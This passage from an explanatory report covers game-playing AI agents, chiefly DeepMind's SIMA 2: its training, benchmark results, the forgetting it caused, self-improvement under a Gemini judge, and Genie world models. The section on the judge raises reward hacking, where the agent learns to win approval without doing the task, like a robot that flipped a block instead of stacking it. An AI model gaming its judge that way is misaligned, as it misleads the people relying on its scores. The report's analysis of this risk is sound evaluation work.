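Even the two diamond percentages aren't comparable. Dreamer 4's episodes were twice as long, but it had to break blocks at normal speed and craft with the mouse.

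The difference in input matters most for the Gemini agents. Mineflayer reports which blocks surround a player, including those behind rock, so a program can look up where ore is, while a human player would have to dig to find it. It also reports the dragon's internal state, and an add-on plans routes around obstacles. The Dreamer agents had to learn to recognise objects and find their way from pictures.

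Easy difficulty helped too, since monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Dying also set the Gemini agents back much less than it did DreamerV3, whose episode ended when it died. The Gemini agents could return and often recover their belongings. At one point all four jumped into the void on purpose, because emptying the End would reset a dragon that had got stuck.

The agents' prior knowledge can't be measured in the same units either. DreamerV3 started with none and Dreamer 4 with a known number of hours of recorded play, but nobody has reported how much of Gemini's training data concerned Minecraft. Faldor and colleagues say their run tests whether an agent can turn such knowledge into working programs over a long task, not whether it can play an unfamiliar game. They also acknowledge that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse, as DeepMind's SIMA 2 does, is still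 much harder.

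## SIMA 2: a game-playing agent built on a language model

SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent from November 2025, plays video games by watching the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. This is closer to how a person plays than the way the Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon played. SIMA 2 is built on a Gemini language model, so it starts with knowledge from human writing and pictures. It then learns first from recordings of people playing and later from reward.

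SIMA 2's predecessor, SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), appeared in March 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) presented it as a shift from agents for individual games to one agent that follows instructions in many games, and said that high scores were not the aim. According to Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025), the first SIMA learned over 600 skills, such as turning left or climbing a ladder. But it had learned language only from the notes attached to its training recordings, so it did not understand words missing from those notes. It also could not write text.

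### What the agent sees and does

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent whose network is Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Gemini fast enough to play in real time. The agent receives an instruction, recent pictures of the screen and the text it has already written. It responds with text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. Unlike the dragon-killing agents, it gets no hidden data from the game.

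SIMA 2 can also write messages to the user and reasoning for itself. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it wrote that this meant the red house down the street, then walked there. Writing this reasoning takes many passes through the network, so it isn't learned intuition in the sense this report has used so far. The agent can act without writing reasoning first, which is closer to how DQN chose its moves.

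### From human play to reward

Most of the training data came from people playing in seven commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky, and three research environments. In some sessions, one person played freely and described the recording afterwards. In others, one person gave instructions while another carried them out. The second method ties words to actions more reliably, because a player describing a recording might write "go to the campfire" when they had only happened to walk past it.

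The researchers cut most of these recordings into short clips, each with one instruction. They trained Gemini to produce the player's actions from the pictures and the instruction. They mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data to limit forgetting.

Recordings of play contain no reasoning, so DeepMind used a larger model, Gemini Pro, to add thoughts and dialogue to a fairly small number of good recordings. These additions fitted what was on the screen at each moment. SIMA 2 learned from these examples to connect reasoning with action, but the thoughts were invented, and the players may have had quite different reasons for what they did. Some examples also included moments of doing nothing, so that the agent would learn to stop when it had finished.

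Reinforcement learning was the last stage of training. Each task consisted of a saved position in a game, an instruction and a program that checked whether the agent had succeeded. Paid participants explored the games from random positions and suggested many of the tasks. The researchers dropped tasks that people could not finish within the time limit. SIMA 2 earned reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about its surroundings, and some tasks had extra rewards for following instructions well.

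The SIMA Team does not report how well the agent played before this last stage, so it is unclear how much of SIMA 2's skill came from reward and how much from imitation.

### Results in the games it trained on

In the research environments, the tests could check the game's internal state. Commercial games rarely expose it, so programs scanned the screen for messages, such as a notice that the player had collected wood. Where neither method worked, five people judged a video of each attempt.

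Some tests gave several instructions in a row and counted only a complete sequence as a success. An agent that completes each step 80% of the time would complete three in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Other tests required the agent to keep nearly still after finishing, which excluded some accidental successes.

The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's average success rate and came close to the rate of experienced players. Time limits favored the agent in this comparison. Some tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and people lost time because they weren't paying attention at the start and the connection to the game was slow. They did better without the limits.

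The remaining gap was clearest in resource gathering and combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for instance, a player usually has to creep up from downwind and strike quickly, or chase it.

The team also tested Gemini models that had not learned from gameplay. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and the larger Pro model in 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts. General knowledge of games evidently wasn't enough to play them through a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 1, which had learned from gameplay but lacked Gemini's knowledge, succeeded about half as often as SIMA 2.

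So neither source of knowledge was enough by itself. Gemini's contribution is harder to judge, because SIMA 2 differed from SIMA 1 in other ways, including the written reasoning and an additional training game. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same recordings from random weights, but the team reports no such test.

### Two games it had never played

The researchers kept two games out of training. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village. The other was Minecraft, where the agent tried 50 tasks from a research collection called MineDojo, each from 15 different starting situations.

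SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by "over 10%" in each game. This presumably means percentage points, since SIMA 1 could do almost nothing in Minecraft. Of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 1 completed only harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 had successes in 26.

SIMA 2 may have succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts. If one success in 15 attempts was enough for a task to count, as seems likely, an agent with a 10% chance per attempt would get credit for the task 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

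For comparison, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded in about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and about 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The researchers counted only first attempts because people learned so fast that they were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. They conclude that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a human newcomer, but caution against overinterpreting the comparison. People more often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly.

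Another weakness of the comparison is that a person new to Minecraft may know little about it, whereas Gemini's training very probably included a lot of writing about the game. The researchers chose Minecraft partly to see how far the agent could rely on that knowledge. ASKA is a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game, because it only became available in June 2024. It still shares some activities with the training games, such as crafting and gathering wood.

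Both tests still count as zero-shot transfer, but some of what transferred came from Gemini rather than from other games. The clearest evidence is that SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. It also interpreted an axe emoji and a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. Its ability to work the controls must have come mainly from gameplay training, because untuned Gemini did so badly.

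In a third new game, The Gunk, the player cleans up a planet with a suction device that has no equivalent in the training games. SIMA 2 used the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" to determine that it had to hold down the mouse button. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the story with a person giving it instructions. The team gives no success rate for this example.

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, found SIMA 2 interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he calls real-time play from pictures alone "hard mode".

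### What Gemini lost

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting in a language model too. The SIMA Team measured this by giving SIMA 2 tests of programming, mathematics and science. The figures show the change relative to the original model's score:

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
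| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model scored 60 points in mathematics, for example, SIMA 2 would score about 45 after imitation and 51 after reinforcement learning. The team calls the overall loss minor, which is reasonable compared with earlier work in which training only on actions destroyed a model's ability to converse. But the loss is not trivial in mathematics and science, where SIMA 2 lost between a seventh and a fifth of the original model's score.

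One way around the loss is to leave the difficult reasoning to another model. In some demonstrations, Gemini Pro processed the recent video, kept a written summary and sent instructions to SIMA 2, which handled the controls. Together they followed a complicated diagram to build a campfire. Gemini Pro's own weights did not change, so it kept its original abilities. The summary also helped with SIMA 2's short memory, which the team had limited so that the agent could react quickly.

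### Gemini as task setter and judge

People had supplied the recordings and most of the tasks. The team then tried to let SIMA 2 improve in ASKA without more recordings or tasks from people. A Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that seems achievable. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 trains on these scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

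XLand's program also chose tasks for its agents, but it could calculate the reward exactly from the positions of the objects. In ASKA, the judge has only the video. The researchers instructed it to consider whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, and they counted a score of 50 or more as a success. They adjusted these instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recordings.

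DeepMind first tested the method on a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded in fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed the threshold for success on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with several hours' experience of the game.

The same kind of judge supplied both the rewards and these results, so the agent may have learned partly to get approval without completing the task. Suppose SIMA 2 makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 10. If the judge approves all 10 but also approves a tenth of the 90 failures, 9 of the 19 approved attempts are failures, and training reinforces those too. Random mistakes like these do less harm as real successes become more common. Consistent mistakes are worse because if the judge always approves a certain kind of failure, training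 makes that failure more frequent, much as the Lego robot learned to flip its block instead of stacking it.

Similar caution applies to comparisons with human players' scores. The judge also marks down unnecessary actions, so a person who completes a task but looks around on the way could score lower than an agent that goes straight to it.

A second experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, gives better evidence of real improvement. Gemini concentrated on skills needed to advance in the game. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in its training games, and Gemini set tasks that made it practise using the menu. Afterwards, with a person giving the instructions, the agent got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. Generous judging can't explain this result, because a player either has a shelter or doesn't.

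SIMA 2 practiced in ASKA without human demonstrations, but its earlier training had used them. Google DeepMind's description of this improvement as entirely independent of human demonstrations is therefore true only of the practice. Because of the earlier training, SIMA 2 could already do some of the tasks, so it had rewards to learn from, whereas DQN never did in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Practice in generated worlds

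SIMA 2 has also practised in worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind world model from August 2025. Genie 3 creates a 3D scene from a written description or a picture, then generates each new view as the user moves. It produces 24 frames a second, according to NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, a conference talk summary. The simulation responds only to the agent's actions and has no information about the agent's goals, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*, so Gemini had to judge success here too.

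The researchers let SIMA 2 practise in realistic city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. They then tested it in natural landscapes it had not practised in, on tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the new ones.

This suggests that skills SIMA 2 taught itself can carry over to scenes that look very different. But most of the tasks only involved finding the way to something. The same network also generated both kinds of scene, so part of the gain may come from getting used to how Genie 3 responds to the controls. The Genie experiment is better evidence of transfer than the ASKA shelter, which is more convincing as evidence of a new skill.

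Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026. The new version adds sound, more natural human movement and better physics. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a Gemini model breaks a complex event into steps and adjusts them while the scene is running. In principle, a training program could use this to create more demanding situations for an agent, such as a collision or interference from another person.

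Google DeepMind's official product page for Genie 4 lists training agents like SIMA among the model's future applications, so this is still only a possibility. The page also shows an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and Genie 4 generates a simulation that follows it. This tests Genie 4's ability to depict a plan and doesn't measure robot learning.

The short length of scenes is another obstacle. Gangwar writes that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, but the official page gives around a minute of continuous interaction. That is long enough to look for a mushroom, but far too short for a task like building a shelter, which SIMA 2 spent an hour on. Objects can also change or disappear during a scene. If the mushroom disappears, the agent may fail even though it acted correctly, and training will treat the failure as the agent's mistake.

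### Whether reward is enough

SIMA 2 depends on human data at almost every stage, including the Gemini models that set its tasks and judge it. By contrast, *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues, proposed that trying to maximise reward in a sufficiently rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

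TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists*, a review of the paper, explains the argument with a squirrel whose only reward is to avoid hunger. The squirrel must see and move well to find nuts, store them for the winter, remember where they are, and stop other animals from stealing them. It needs no separate goal for each ability, because avoiding hunger requires them all. On this view, an artificial agent would develop perception, memory and social skills if its reward depended on them.

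The argument plausibly explains why such abilities are useful, but gives little indication of how long learning them would take. Silver and his co-authors acknowledged that they could not guarantee efficient learning. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat made this his main criticism, comparing pure trial and error to monkeys typing at random forever. He also objected that reinforcement learning assumes someone has already defined the reward and the possible actions, and he considers defining them a large part of the problem of intelligence.

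Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works on neuroscience, was more favourable and called the paper a possible milestone. She questioned its treatment of social behaviour as personal gain, since animals take great risks for their young. She thought the theory could account for this by extending an individual's reward to include those it is attached to.

SIMA 2 partly answers both of Roitblat's objections, but it does not support *Reward is Enough*. Imitating people shortened the search, and a language model defined the rewards, so SIMA 2 relied on human data for much of what he said reward could not do alone. However, nobody has shown that the human recordings were necessary. Untuned Gemini succeeded in 3.2% of tasks, so reinforcement learning might have been able to start from the untuned model.

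Silver and Sutton's position is strongest once the agent has caught up with people. AlphaGo Zero's reward came from the rules of Go, so it could be rewarded for a winning move that no expert would have considered. SIMA 2's judge can reward only what Gemini recognises as success, and Gemini learned that largely from people. SIMA 2 could still learn from this judge to complete familiar tasks better than any person. The judge would be less useful where even experts can't tell a good result from a bad one by watching, unless the reward also depended on some measurable outcome.

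In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that agents should increasingly learn from their own interaction with the world instead of from human data. The SIMA 2 paper partly agrees, and cites the essay when it describes the aim of building agents that learn by acting, but the two differ on how much an agent should learn from human data before it starts learning from experience.

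Both men now run companies based on their view. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment, at a valuation of $5 billion. Its new co-founders include Lasse Espeholt, who led the work on IMPALA, and Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL.

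Sutton started Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes the lab's goal as an agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. The agent's planned design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a course of action that lasts for many steps. The agent would use a world model to predict where each option leads, according to 钟 (2026) in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*.

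Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with them. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator or agent, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. This is an objection both to relying on worlds like Genie's and to keeping SIMA 2's weights fixed during play. SIMA 2 does learn from its attempts, but only in separate rounds of training.

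Sutton's argument concerns an agent that has to cope with whatever it meets, so the football robots' success after training in simulation doesn't refute it. But an agent that learns continuously must do so without forgetting what it already knows. Sutton says this forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from continual backprop, a method he and his colleagues developed. Oak Lab has not yet shown this in an agent with anything like SIMA 2's range of skills.
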